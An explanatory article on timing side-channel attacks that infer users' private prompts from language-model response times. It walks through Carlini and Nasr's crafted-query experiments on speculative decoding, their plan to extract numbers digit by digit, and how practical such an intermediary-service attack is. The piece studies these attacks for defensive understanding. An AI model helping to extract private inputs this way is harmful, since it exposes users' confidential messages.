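# Blind timing attacks on private prompts by services built on another company's language model

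## Blind SQL injection, response times and how language models are served

A blind timing attack on a private prompt is an attempt to work out what someone wrote to a language model from how long the model takes to reply, without seeing the message or the answer. A user types something into an app or a website. The company behind it, the intermediary service, puts its own fixed text (the template) around the user's words (the private input) and sends the result to a language model run by a second company, the model provider. Security researchers worry about the case where the intermediary service can't read the private input or the reply, but still writes the template and can see when the reply arrives.

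In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) argued that a malicious company in that position could learn about the private input anyway. It would send crafted queries, requests worded so that the response time depends on what the user wrote, and draw conclusions from the delays. Carlini and Nasr, both at Google DeepMind, compared this to an attack from web security: "Think of it like a 'blind SQL injection' attack". Much of their argument rests on this comparison, so this section starts with the database attack, which is old and well understood.

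### SQL injection and its blind form

Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. A news site that looks up articles by number will typically have a query written in advance, with a gap for the number the visitor asks for. If the site pastes the visitor's text straight into the gap, the database receives a single string and can't tell which part came from the programmer and which from the visitor. A visitor who supplies a fragment of SQL instead of a number can then change what the query does, so that it returns every row of a table, say, or deletes the table. The usual remedy is to send the query and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the data can't act as a command. Programmers have had this remedy for some two decades, but the flaw still turns up. In 2015 attackers used it to take the personal data of roughly 157,000 customers of the British telecoms company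 TalkTalk.

In the simple version of SQL injection, the stolen data appears on the page, but many sites show only a generic error message or the one article they would show anyway. OWASP's *Blind SQL Injection*, a reference page from a software security foundation, describes how an attacker can still get data from these sites by asking the database true-or-false questions and working out each answer from how the site behaves. The attacker adds each question to the site's own query as a condition. Sometimes the article appears as usual when the condition is true and is missing when it is false. If the page looks the same either way, the attacker can add an instruction to pause when the condition is true. In OWASP's example, the database waits ten seconds if the first letter of its name is an A. Several database systems have a built-in command for waiting, and where an attacker cannot use one,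 repeating a slow calculation a few million times also causes a delay.

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about hidden data. One predicate reveals little, but a well-chosen series quickly narrows the possibilities. Suppose the hidden value is 687, and the attacker knows only that it is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The attacker first tests whether the value is above 500, and the page hangs, which means yes. The next test is whether it is above 750, and the page comes back at once, which means no. The third is whether it is above 625, and the page hangs again. These three answers leave the 125 numbers from 626 to 750. Further halvings leave at most 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally one. Ten answers are always enough because they can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways, which gives each of the thousand candidates its own pattern. For N candidates the attacker needs log₂ N questions, rounded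 up, so a million candidates take 20. Trying the thousand values one by one would take about 500 questions on average.

The same method works on text. Microsoft's *Time-Based Blind SQL Injection with Heavy Queries* reproduces an example in which the database pauses for five seconds if one chosen bit of a hidden string is 1. A character stored in one byte has eight bits, so an attacker needs eight queries to read it and 64 to read an eight-character password. The pauses would total at most 320 seconds.

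These calculations assume that every answer is right. That is reasonable for a database, which evaluates the condition exactly and then waits for as long as the attacker specified. When the delays are less reliable, a wrong answer to the first question sends the halving search into the wrong half of the range, and the other nine questions cannot correct the error. Real attacks on databases also have this problem to a small extent. OWASP warns that small irregularities, such as slight differences between the clocks in a cluster of servers, can easily disrupt automated tools.

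### Timing side channels

In a time-based injection, the attacker deliberately causes the delay. A timing side channel is a leak in which a system's ordinary running time reveals something about hidden data. The differences in timing are unintended and usually a by-product of making the system fast, because a program that skips unnecessary work takes less time on some inputs than on others.

The classic timing attack comes from cryptography. Encryption software takes slightly different times on different inputs. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher (1996) showed that these differences can reveal a whole secret key, not just a minor property such as how many of its binary digits are ones.

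RSA and Diffie-Hellman both involve raising a number to a secret power, which is the key. A simple program goes through the key's binary digits in turn and performs an extra multiplication only where the digit is 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved. An attacker who already knows the first few digits can therefore repeat the computation up to that point for each message on record, and predict how long the next multiplication would take if the program performed it. If the messages with a slow predicted multiplication also tend to be slow overall, the digit is probably a 1, and if the two are unrelated, it is probably a 0. The attacker then moves on to the next digit and reuses the same timings. Unlike the halving search above, this method reveals mistakes, because after one wrong digit the predictions stop matching the measured times. The attacker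 can then go back and try the other value.

On a 120-megahertz Pentium, one complete operation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a millisecond. With 250 timings, Kocher's method still distinguished a correct guess about a single step from an incorrect one in 88.5 percent of trials.

Kocher's paper also covers noise, meaning all variation in the timings that is unrelated to the secret. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly as the square of the noise. If 1,000 measurements are enough to break a system whose times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second multiplies the noise by 100 and the number of measurements by 10,000, to ten million. Kocher thought ten million was probably more than most attackers could collect, but did not consider that adequate protection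 by the standards of cryptography.

Timings are much noisier on websites than on a single Pentium, and timing attacks on websites long had a reputation for working only in the laboratory. In August 2024, James Kettle's *Listen to the whispers* reported on tests against 30,000 live sites. The first idea failed. Many programs check a secret code one character at a time and stop at the first mismatch, so in theory a better guess takes longer to reject. But each character adds only about five nanoseconds, which is too little for an attacker to detect over the internet. According to Kettle, what matters is the size of the timing difference (the signal) relative to everything else that affects the timing (the noise). Repeating the measurement helps, but once the noise heavily outweighs the signal, an attacker soon needs billions of repetitions.

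Progress came mostly from reducing noise. In 2020, researchers found that they could cancel out the network's irregular delays by making two requests arrive at a server together and checking which reply came back first. Refinements of this technique reduced the smallest time difference that Kettle had personally exploited from 30,000 microseconds to 200. At that resolution, response times can reveal unexpected details about websites. For example, one server refused every connection, but took 50 milliseconds to refuse a request containing a header it recognised and 30 to refuse any other. Caches, which store earlier results so that the server need not compute them again, produced some of the largest differences.

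Differences in response time were easier to detect than to understand. In one test, a firewall that spent longer on suspicious requests caused a delay that looked like a sign that the server was running commands from outside. Another site replied 0.2 milliseconds faster to a certain kind of malformed input, and Kettle had a plausible guess about the cause but found no use for it. The survey also found one fully blind SQL injection, from replies that took 162 milliseconds in one case and 170 in the other, but someone had already reported it. Kettle conceded that an attacker hardly needs fine timing when they can make the database sleep.

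### How a request reaches a hosted model

A company that builds on someone else's model usually adds its own text to the user's message. OpenAI's developer guide *Latency optimization* gives sample templates for a customer service bot, which contain instructions, an example of a good answer, space for documents the bot has looked up, and a marked slot for the customer's message. The provider may add text too. OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching gives the order of a full prompt as a hidden system message from OpenAI, definitions of any tools the model can use, the developer's instructions, and then the conversation. Such a prompt resembles a database query with a gap for user input. In SQL injection the attacker is an outsider who fills the gap in a query written by the site's owner, whereas in Carlini and Nasr's scenario the attacker is the company that wrote the text around the gap,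 and the secret is what the user typed.

Software then cuts the whole prompt into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes as units. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Spelling, capital letters and a leading space can change how the software divides a word.

The model handles those tokens in two stages, which Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, set out in the course of designing a defence against timing attacks. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In the second, decode, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on all the ones before it. The delay between sending the request and receiving the first token is the time to first token. It consists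 mostly of waiting in a queue and of prefill. For a reply of N tokens, Yan and Zhang write the total as

total time = time to first token + the N − 1 gaps between successive tokens.

Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, the documentation for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, gives customers nearly the same formula, with an average gap multiplied by the number of tokens.

Generating an answer usually takes a language model far longer than processing the prompt, a stage called prefill. OpenAI tells developers that halving the output may halve the response time, while halving the prompt may save only 1 to 5 percent. Very long prompts are an exception. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* that the computation in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt of 32,000 tokens needs four times as much as one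 of 16,000. Some models also generate reasoning tokens, which take time to produce even though OpenAI does not show them as answer text.

ComputeSDK's *Anthropic (Direct) AI Gateway Benchmarks*, a vendor's measurements from July 2026, reports a median time to first token of 521 milliseconds for direct calls to Anthropic's service. The tokens then arrived at a median rate of 88 a second, or about one every 11 milliseconds. At these speeds, a 200-token reply takes about 2.8 seconds, including the wait for the first token.

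Most people dislike waiting that long at an empty screen, so providers stream the reply, sending each piece as soon as the model has generated it. By 2024 all the largest providers did this, according to Carlini and Nasr. Streaming does not make the full reply finish any sooner, as Microsoft notes. It does let an observer measure when each chunk of the reply arrives, rather than only the total time for the request.

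The number of chunks depends on the use. Agrawal and colleagues tabulated production requests that Microsoft's Azure cloud recorded in 2024. In conversations, the median prompt was 928 tokens and the median reply was 41. In coding requests, the median reply was eight tokens. An observer of a typical exchange would therefore have a few dozen gaps between chunks to measure, and sometimes fewer than ten.

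Encryption protects the content of this traffic between the user's device and the provider, but it does nothing about the moment at which each packet arrives. Carlini and Nasr built this into their definition of the problem: they assumed a perfect encryption algorithm that leaks nothing about the content, and gave the attacker only the list of arrival times. (Encrypted packets also have a size, which can give away the length of the tokens inside. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, classes that as a separate kind of side channel.)

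A long delay helps a timing attack only to the extent that it varies with the private input. Carlini and Nasr observe that classical timing attacks are hard because they depend on differences of microseconds, whereas a language model can take a fraction of a second to produce a single token. On ComputeSDK's figures, the gap between two tokens is more than fifty times the 200 microseconds that Kettle could exploit on the web. But much of the variation in a language model's delays has causes other than the private input. Microsoft names system load as one of the main influences on response time. The provider's computers also process requests in batches, so a short request may wait for someone else's long one, and content filters add time when they check the prompt and the reply. Anthropic's *Reducing latency* lists the underlying infrastructure as a factor in response time. None of this noise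 depends on what the user wrote, and an intermediary service can't control most of it.

The content of a request can affect its response time in three ways. Predictable text can arrive faster because some methods of speeding up a model do less work on easy passages. One such method is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. Carlini and Nasr give the example that the token after "1 + 2 =" is easier to predict than the one after "log(53.5) =". Longer replies take more time, so anything in the private input that leads the model to write more also delays the end of the reply. And if the provider has kept its computation for the start of an earlier prompt in a prompt cache, a new prompt that begins with the same tokens can skip that part of prefill, and its first token arrives sooner.

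## The scenario: a service that writes the prompt but cannot read the conversation

Carlini and Nasr consider two kinds of attacker. A passive attacker only watches the encrypted traffic between a user and a model provider. This could be a dishonest internet company, someone who has broken into a router, or a person on the same wireless network. An active attacker also controls part of what the user sends, but learns only how long the reply took. Either may want to learn something approximate, such as the language or topic of the conversation, or something exact, such as whether the user mentioned a particular PIN.

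The intermediary service is an active attacker. Carlini and Nasr's example is a research tool that helps people explore topics. The question stays private on the user's device, but the device can send several requests to the model, and the company behind the tool can word its own part of each request differently. Carlini and Nasr concede that research topics might not be very sensitive, but say the same attack could extract information that is.

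They also admit that this kind of attacker "may seem to be extremely strong". The most similar attack in cryptography is the chosen-plaintext attack, in which an attacker has a system encrypt chosen messages and then studies the results.

| Party | Sees the template | Sees the private input and the reply | Sees the response times | Control over the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Writes the private input |
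| Intermediary service | Yes | No | Yes | Writes the template and can cause repeated requests |
| Model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs the model and may add text of its own |
| Network observer | No | No | Yes | None |

The company must be unable to read either the user's question or the model's reply. Carlini and Nasr point out that an attacker who could read the reply could simply instruct the model to repeat the private text. The scenario therefore needs a product that delivers answers to users without letting the company that built it see them.

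Later descriptions sometimes leave out the condition that the attacker controls part of the user's request. *Beyond Data Privacy* describes attackers who craft inputs, measure the delays and infer something about a user's hidden conversation history, but does not explain how the crafted input and the hidden history come to be in the same request. With speculative decoding, they must be in the same request because the speed of a reply depends on the text in that request. A stranger who sends a crafted question from their own account learns only about that question. Shared prompt caches are different because one customer's request can speed up another's.

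### What counts as a successful attack

Carlini and Nasr define the attack as a guessing game about a predicate, which they write φ. The predicate can be as narrow as "the message is exactly this sentence" or as broad as "this is about medical advice". "The message contains the number 527" is somewhere in between. The user flips a coin and sends either a message m for which φ is true or one for which it is false. The model streams its reply, and the attacker receives the arrival times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and nothing else. The attack succeeds if

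probability that the attacker guesses φ(m) correctly > 1/2.

The coin prevents the attacker from doing well just by knowing what people usually write. If one message in a hundred were about medicine, an attacker who always guessed "not medicine" would be right 99 percent of the time without measuring anything. With the coin, the same strategy would be right half the time.

Carlini and Nasr assume the attacker can prepare by sending the same system as many requests as it can afford, using messages it already knows, and recording how long the replies take. They do not normally assume it has access to the model's internal workings.

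An active attacker can also add some text of its own, c, to the private input. Write T(m + c) for the time the model takes to respond to the two together. Carlini and Nasr measure how much a given wording gives away by the difference in expected response time:

signal(c) = | average T(m + c) when φ(m) is true − average T(m + c) when φ(m) is false |

The attacker looks for the c that makes this as large as possible. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, because the attacker can find out in practice whether "true" is the slow case or the fast one.

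Suppose replies take 1.24 seconds on average when the predicate is true and 1.20 seconds when it is false, so the signal is 40 milliseconds. Its usefulness depends on how much individual times vary, which the formula leaves out. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400 milliseconds in both cases, the attacker's best strategy with one reply is to guess "true" whenever it takes longer than 1.22 seconds. That guess is right about 52 percent of the time. This counts as a successful attack under the definition, though few users would worry about it.

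Repetition makes the attack more serious. If the variation is pure noise and the company can time the same request 400 times, the average has a standard deviation of only 20 milliseconds, and the guess is right about 84 percent of the time. But some of the variation may come from the messages themselves, because questions about medicine vary widely and some lead to quicker replies than others. Repeating a question averages out delays from a busy server, but not the effect of the question itself. This is less of a problem for narrow predicates, where every possible message might be the same sentence with a different number in it, so little else can vary.

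The signal formula also misses some differences that an attacker in the game could detect, because it compares average times. It would give zero for two cases that take equally long but pause in different places. The attacker could still tell them apart because it receives every arrival time.

### How far the database comparison holds

The attack has the same parts as a blind SQL injection. The user's message corresponds to the hidden table, the company's wording to the injected text, and a long or short delay again stands for yes or no. In OWASP's description, the attacker prepares by trying a condition that is certain to be false and then one that is certain to be true, to check that the site reacts differently. Carlini and Nasr's attacker prepares in much the same way, by timing messages it wrote itself.

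Repeating a query is harder against a language model than against a database. A password in a database stays there, so the attacker can query it again the next day. The user's message is available only while the model is processing a request that contains it, so every crafted query needs a fresh copy of the message. For attacks that combine many timings, Carlini and Nasr therefore assume that the attacker can make the victim issue repeated queries with the same underlying prompt.

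The answers are less reliable too, because a language model may misread a question or get it wrong. In the attack on speculative decoding, the delay depends on whether the large target model accepts what the small draft model proposed, and only indirectly on the answer. In one of Carlini and Nasr's laboratory tests, the small model always answered "no" and the large one was right about 97 percent of the time, so a disagreement usually meant "yes". If both models had been good at the question, they would have agreed whatever the answer was, and the timing would have revealed little. A question can therefore be too easy for this attack to work, which isn't a problem when attacking a database.

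An attacker who can't reliably detect a one-second pause in a database's response can request a ten-second pause instead. With a language model, the attacker can look for wording that produces a larger timing difference, but the provider controls how the model runs, and a routine software change could shrink or remove the difference.

Databases have a proper remedy as well, the parameterised query, which keeps the command and the data apart. In December 2025, David C warned security professionals not to assume that language models have an equivalent, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model receives the instructions and the data as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which part is data, or train the model to give priority to the instructions, but these methods only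 add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

That warning is about outsiders, such as a job applicant who hides an instruction to the model in a CV. It applies only partly to Carli​ni and Nasr's scenario, because the attacker there is the one who is supposed to write the instructions. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would correctly treat the template as instructions and the user's message as data, but the template could still contain a question about the message. Parameterised queries have the same limit, because they were designed to protect a programmer from visitors to the site and don't restrict what the programmer writes.

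David C's suggested description of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" fits better. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. In Carlini and Nasr's scenario, the model is allowed to read the user's message but the company is not, so the company tries to get the model to read it in a way that can be detected from the timing.

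### Why most services already have the text

The scenario requires that the company cannot read what the user types, but at most services it can. A developer who builds on OpenAI's models gets a secret key, which OpenAI uses to identify the developer's requests and bill the right account. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells developers never to put this key in a web page or mobile app, where users could take it, and always to send requests through their own server. The user's message therefore goes to the company's server, which adds the template and passes everything on to OpenAI, and the reply comes back by the same route. Encryption protects the message on its way to the server and on its way to OpenAI, but the company can read it on the server, so a dishonest company can save a copy without a timing attack.

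Users who bring their own API key may be in the same position. A customer of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, wanted the editor to communicate only with the customer's own model server. A reply in *How to use cursor directly with only my model API?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, said this was not possible because requests first go to Cursor's servers, where the company adds its instructions and other context: "That's where we do our final prompt building." As in Carlini and Nasr's scenario, Cursor writes the template around other people's requests to other companies' models, but the text of those requests also passes through its servers.

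A company could also release an app that contacts the model provider directly from the user's phone. Carlini and Nasr probably have this arrangement in mind, since they say that the user's input remains on the device. But the company wrote the app, which puts the user's words into the template and displays the answer. With a few more lines of code, the app would send the company a copy of everything. Carlini and Nasr don't say what would prevent this.

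A company might time responses instead of copying users' messages because it fears getting caught. A researcher who inspected the app's traffic could find it sending users' messages to the company, while a record of response times would look much less suspicious. But the app would also have to send the provider a series of strange questions about each message, which both the provider and the researcher could read.

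For a timing attack to be worth the trouble, then, something that the company doesn't control has to keep the text away from it. There are several ways to do this in principle:

- Independent auditors could check the app's code and every later update to it.
- The app could run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can send out.
- The phone's operating system could collect the message itself, insert it into the company's template and display the answer, without letting the app touch either.
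- The company's server could run inside sealed hardware that its own staff can't see into.

Each of these would also have to let the company learn the response times, which is awkward to combine with hiding the message. A program that handles the message can usually time the response too. If the sandbox lets the program report freely to the company, it can report the message, and if the sandbox lets nothing out, the company doesn't get the times either. Only an arrangement that blocks the text but lets the times through would leave the company in the position that Carlini and Nasr assume.

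### Products that come close

No publicly documented product appears to divide access in exactly this way, and Carlini and Nasr do not name one. A few existing products have some of the features this scenario requires.

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that outside builders set up for a particular purpose. The builder writes the instructions, and the user's conversation takes place inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders "cannot view individual conversations that users have with their GPTs". So the builder writes the template but can't see the private input or the reply, as the scenario requires. However, OpenAI mentions no timing data for builders, and the conversation doesn't run in the builder's own app, where the builder could measure the timing.

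Builders can also get at the text more easily by connecting a GPT to an outside service. ChatGPT may then send relevant parts of the user's input to that service, in some cases after asking the user for approval. OpenAI does not check what such services do with the data. This example will soon be out of date, because OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs in favour of plugins. The standard retirement date is December 11, 2026, with a later date in February 2027 for some organisations.

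Anthropic's artifacts fit a different part of the scenario. They include small apps that Anthropic's model, Claude, codes from a builder's description, and these apps can send queries to Claude. The June 2025 launch announcement, *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude*, gives the example of apps that make several calls to Claude for one complex task. Each person uses an app through their own Claude account, and the usage counts against that person's limits, so a long series of crafted queries would use up the victim's allowance, which the victim might notice.

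At launch, the apps could not contact outside services or store data between sessions. The builder's code could handle a user's message and send Claude questions about it, but these limits left no obvious way for the code to send the builder anything, including the message and the response times.

Anthropic has since added two kinds of storage. *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* describes personal storage, which only the user can see, and shared storage, which everyone who uses the app can see. The builder decides which data goes where. Users get a notice the first time they open an app with shared storage, and Anthropic advises them to check for it before they enter anything sensitive. An app with shared storage could save the user's message there, so a dishonest builder would again have no reason to infer it from delays.

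WhatsApp is the closest example of a company that can't read its own users' requests. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so its owner, Meta, can't read them, but some users want AI to summarise them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that AI on a server normally requires the provider to see the request. In Meta's system, the user's phone instead sends the messages to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed section of a computer whose hardware is designed to keep out even the machine's owner. Before sending them, the phone checks the TEE's software against a log kept by another company. The system is meant to prevent both Meta and WhatsApp from reading the messages or the summary.

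Meta runs both the app and the model, so there is no second company here. Its design also makes repeated questioning difficult, because Meta can't make a phone share data with the system unless the user does something. But Meta did consider attackers who watch from outside the sealed system. Some of the system's models may classify messages, and the amount of data passing to and from them could reveal how they classified a message, so Meta hides that amount. Carlini and Nasr draw the same kind of inference from times instead of traffic sizes. The hardware protection is incomplete. AMD, which makes the processors, treats some side-channel attacks as outside what its sealing technology is meant to prevent, and Meta says that other controls or careful software design can address them.

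Sealing a system against its own operator is difficult. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's pre-launch review of the system, which found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One flaw was that the sealed machine loaded some of its settings after it took the fingerprint of its software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to start a program that recorded every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the machine as genuine. Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into a sealed machine just once copy its credentials, set up a fake server and collect users' messages indefinitely.

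Meta corrected both of these. By launch it had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and deliberately left eight minor ones alone. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems came from how Meta had built the system, not from the idea of sealed hardware, and that other companies' systems are likely to have similar ones. As long as a system has flaws like these, a dishonest insider can take the messages directly. The insider has reason to use timing only when the hardware does keep the messages sealed, so Carlini and Nasr's attack mainly concerns services that have already gone to unusual lengths to keep themselves from reading what their users write.

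## Laboratory experiments with crafted queries

Carlini and Nasr tested crafted queries on open-source language models that they ran themselves. In their first experiment, they identified which of 1,000 known questions a user had asked. In the second, they looked for the first digit of a hidden number, using questions that a large model could answer and a small one couldn't. In the third, they had full access to both models and tried to find useful text by mathematical optimisation, which mostly failed. They tried none of this on a commercial service. When they tested ChatGPT and Claude, they watched the traffic without adding anything to the user's message.

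Most of this work exploits speculative decoding.

### How speculative decoding works

A language model writes one token per run, so writing five tokens takes five runs. But if something else has already proposed five tokens, the model can check them all in a single run by calculating how likely it would have been to write each one. That run takes about as long as writing one token.

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast draft model to make the proposals and the large target model to check them. The two models produce a reply in rounds:

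1. The draft model writes a few tokens, say five, one after another.
2. The target model checks all five in a single run.
3. The system keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the target model rejects, and throws away the rest.
4. The same run of the target model supplies one more token, which either replaces the rejected one or, if there was no rejection, continues the text.

Each round therefore produces one to six tokens. In the standard version, the reply is the same as the one the target model would have written by itself, and only the speed changes.

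The rule for accepting a token depends on how the system chooses its words. Some systems always take the most probable token, in which case the target model accepts a drafted token if it is also its own first choice. Others choose partly at random. If the target model gives a drafted token the probability p and the draft model gave it the probability q, then

chance of acceptance = the smaller of 1 and p/q.

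Suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no". The draft model gives "no" a probability of 90 percent, and the target model gives it 60 percent. The target model then accepts a drafted "no" two-thirds of the time and a drafted "yes" every time, so it accepts 70 percent of drafts overall. This rate is the overlap between the two models' probabilities (10 points on "yes" plus 60 on "no"), and it reaches 100 percent only when their probabilities are identical. The target model replaces a rejected "no" with "yes", so the final answer is "no" 60 percent of the time, the same as if the target model had answered alone.

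A drafted token is useful only if the target model has accepted all the ones before it. If each token has the same chance a of acceptance, a round with five drafted tokens produces on average

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ + a⁵ tokens.

If the target model needs 50 milliseconds for a run and the draft model needs 5, each round takes 75 milliseconds.

| Chance of accepting each drafted token | Average tokens per round | Time for 100 tokens |
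|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7 | 1.6 seconds |
| 60% | 2.4 | 3.1 seconds |
| 30% | 1.4 | 5.3 seconds |

The target model alone would take 5 seconds, so when the models rarely agree, drafting wastes time.

In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) measured the gain on Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, a separate small draft model gave 2.38 tokens per round and made replies 1.54 times as fast. EAGLE-3, a newer method whose drafting component uses the target model's internal state, gave 5.93 tokens per round and made replies 3.44 times as fast. Both methods were even faster on programming tasks, perhaps because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

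The time a reply takes depends on how often two models predict the same text, which depends on the prompt. Carlini and Nasr identified seven other methods with the same weakness. Some train the large model to draft several tokens ahead itself, and one lets it skip part of its computation on easy tokens.

### Identifying one question out of 1,000

Carlini and Nasr could already tell two known messages apart almost perfectly by timing the replies, without adding any text. For the first active experiment, they made the task harder by using one of 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models, as the user's message. The attacker knew the whole list but not which question the user had picked.

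The attacker could also add an instruction to the question, such as a request for a different style or level of detail. Carlini and Nasr prepared 100 instructions and combined each with every question to make 100,000 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the time between packets over the first 100 tokens of the reply.

The added instructions were ordinary requests that Carlini and Nasr chose more or less arbitrarily. They help the attacker because each one makes the model write a different reply to the same question, with fast and slow passages in different places. For each instruction, Carlini and Nasr trained a classifier, a program that guesses the question from the timings. In the attack, the victim's device sends the unknown question once with each instruction, and the attacker combines the guesses.

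A guess from one reply can be poor, but a wrong question is unlikely to fit the timings of many replies. If each reply independently made the right question look twice as likely as a typical wrong one, 20 replies would favour the right question by about a million to one.

With all 100 instructions, Carlini and Nasr identified the question perfectly on each of the five methods they tested (they count five but list six). Twenty instructions were enough if they ignored network delays.

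This is good evidence that many weak timing clues can together identify a question with certainty, and that the problem affects more than one way of speeding up a model. But the conditions favored the attacker, which had timed the exact question in advance with the exact instructions it would use later. If a user typed something that wasn't on the list, a classifier of this kind would still output one of the 1,000 listed questions. The attack also requires sending the same question 20 to 100 times, and the lower figure doesn't account for the network, which is a large part of the difficulty in any remote timing attack.

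Carlini and Nasr don't give accuracy figures for smaller numbers of queries over a network or say how many times they timed each combination, so readers can't tell how close the attack came to making mistakes. Some of the added instructions asked for brief answers, which may have ended before the hundredth token. If so, the length of the answer could have helped the attacker as well as the timing of its tokens.

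### The first digit of a hidden number

The attack in the first experiment works only if the attacker can list everything the user might say. To find more open-ended information, the attacker has to ask the model about it. In the second experiment, the private text contained a secret whole number from 1 to 1,000 and an instruction not to reveal it. The attacker added a question about whether the number began with a particular digit.

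Since the attacker can't see the reply, Carlini and Nasr looked at the delay before the second token. The first token is the model's "yes" or "no", and it takes a full round of drafting and checking either way. If the target model accepts the drafted first token, the same round also produces the second token, so the two arrive almost together. If the target model rejects it, the round produces only the replacement, and the second token needs another round, which adds 75 milliseconds at the speeds assumed above.

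The delay shows only whether the two models agreed, so the attacker needs a question on which agreement and the answer go together:

| Question | Correct answer | Draft model | Target model | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models understand it | No | No | No | Fast |
| Both models understand it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| Only the target model understands it | No | No | No | Fast |
| Only the target model understands it | Yes | No | Yes | Slow |

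A plainly worded question was nearly useless. With a 7-billion-parameter target model, the timing revealed the answer only 56.2 percent of the time. Carlini and Nasr then had another language model reword the question automatically, and the best version reached 97.2 percent. With a 70-billion-parameter target model and a 7-billion-parameter draft model, the best version reached 99.3 percent. The search cost about 20 cents in fees and took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

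The successful questions were harder to follow than the plain one. On the best question for the smaller pair, the draft model always answered "no", while the target model was usually right. (Carlini and Nasr give the size of this draft model as 1.5 billion parameters in one place and 2 billion in another.) The attack needs a gap in ability between the two models, but their absolute ability doesn't matter. The model that could handle the question in the first pair had 7 billion parameters, the same size as the model that fell short in the second.

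A figure like 97.2 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often an attacker would be right by guessing. About one in nine of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 begins with any given digit, so if the test had asked about one digit and drawn the numbers at random, an attacker who always guessed "no" would have been right 89 percent of the time. Carlini and Nasr tested each question on 1,000 randomly selected numbers but don't report how often the correct answer was "yes". They probably balanced the two cases, as in the coin-flip game that defines a successful attack. The plain question's result of 56.2 percent also makes more sense if guessing would have scored 50 percent.

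Carlini and Nasr scored each question by giving it to both models and comparing the results. The 97.2 percent is therefore how often agreement between the models matched the answer, assuming the attacker never misreads a delay. That assumption may be nearly true on a quiet connection, because tens of milliseconds is a long time by the standards of web timing attacks. But a busy server adds other delays, and some servers send several tokens in one packet, which would hide the gap after the first token.

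An outside attacker would also find it harder to choose the question. A company that rents access to a model can't query the provider's draft model separately, and may not know whether there is one. It would have to compare candidate questions by timing the whole system, and those timings are noisy.

The experiment also used only one kind of drafting, in which a small draft model processes the prompt separately from the target model. EAGLE-3 instead drafts from the target model's internal state, and in measurements by Jones and colleagues, the target model accepted much more of what EAGLE-3 drafted. An attack that relies on drafting mistakes might therefore get less information from a service that uses EAGLE-3, but no one seems to have tested this.

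### From three digits to a credit card

Carlini and Nasr write in their abstract that an active attacker can recover personal information such as phone numbers and credit card numbers from open-source systems. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a Schneier on Security blog post about three papers on the subject, presents their work through this abstract. The experiment, however, used numbers of at most four digits, and the success rates are for the first digit only.

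For longer secrets, Carlini and Nasr describe an attack that asks about one digit at a time until only a few thousand possibilities are left, then uses the method of the first experiment to pick out the right one. Carlini and Nasr concede that the attacker will sometimes fail to learn a digit. They report no success rate for the second or third digit, or for a complete number.

The reported test could not have shown that the plan works for long numbers, because it started with only 1,000 possibilities, and the attacker would stop asking about digits once a few thousand remained. The final step is also uncertain. Carlini and Nasr had tested it on 1,000 different questions, whose answers vary widely, but two messages that differ only in one digit of a card number may get almost the same reply, with almost the same timing.

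Small errors also build up. Finding a three-digit number this way can take up to 26 yes-or-no answers, because there are nine possible first digits and ten possibilities for each later one. If each answer is right 97.2 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all 26 will be right slightly less than half the time. A 16-digit number takes up to 143 answers, and the chance that all of them are right is about 2 percent, or 37 percent if each answer is right 99.3 percent of the time. These figures are pessimistic, because an attacker will usually need fewer answers and might notice some contradictions. Repeating a question only helps with random delays, though, and probably won't help if the target model consistently misreads a question about a certain number.

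A different kind of attack gives some idea of how fast success can fall as secret numbers get longer. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) hid random numbers in the prompts of eight commercial models and told the models to keep them secret. The attacker could read the replies, which an intermediary service in Carlini and Nasr's scenario can't do. The models refused to reveal the numbers when asked directly, but their replies to harmless requests still varied slightly with the secret, apparently mainly because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it. A trained decoder can detect this avoidance.

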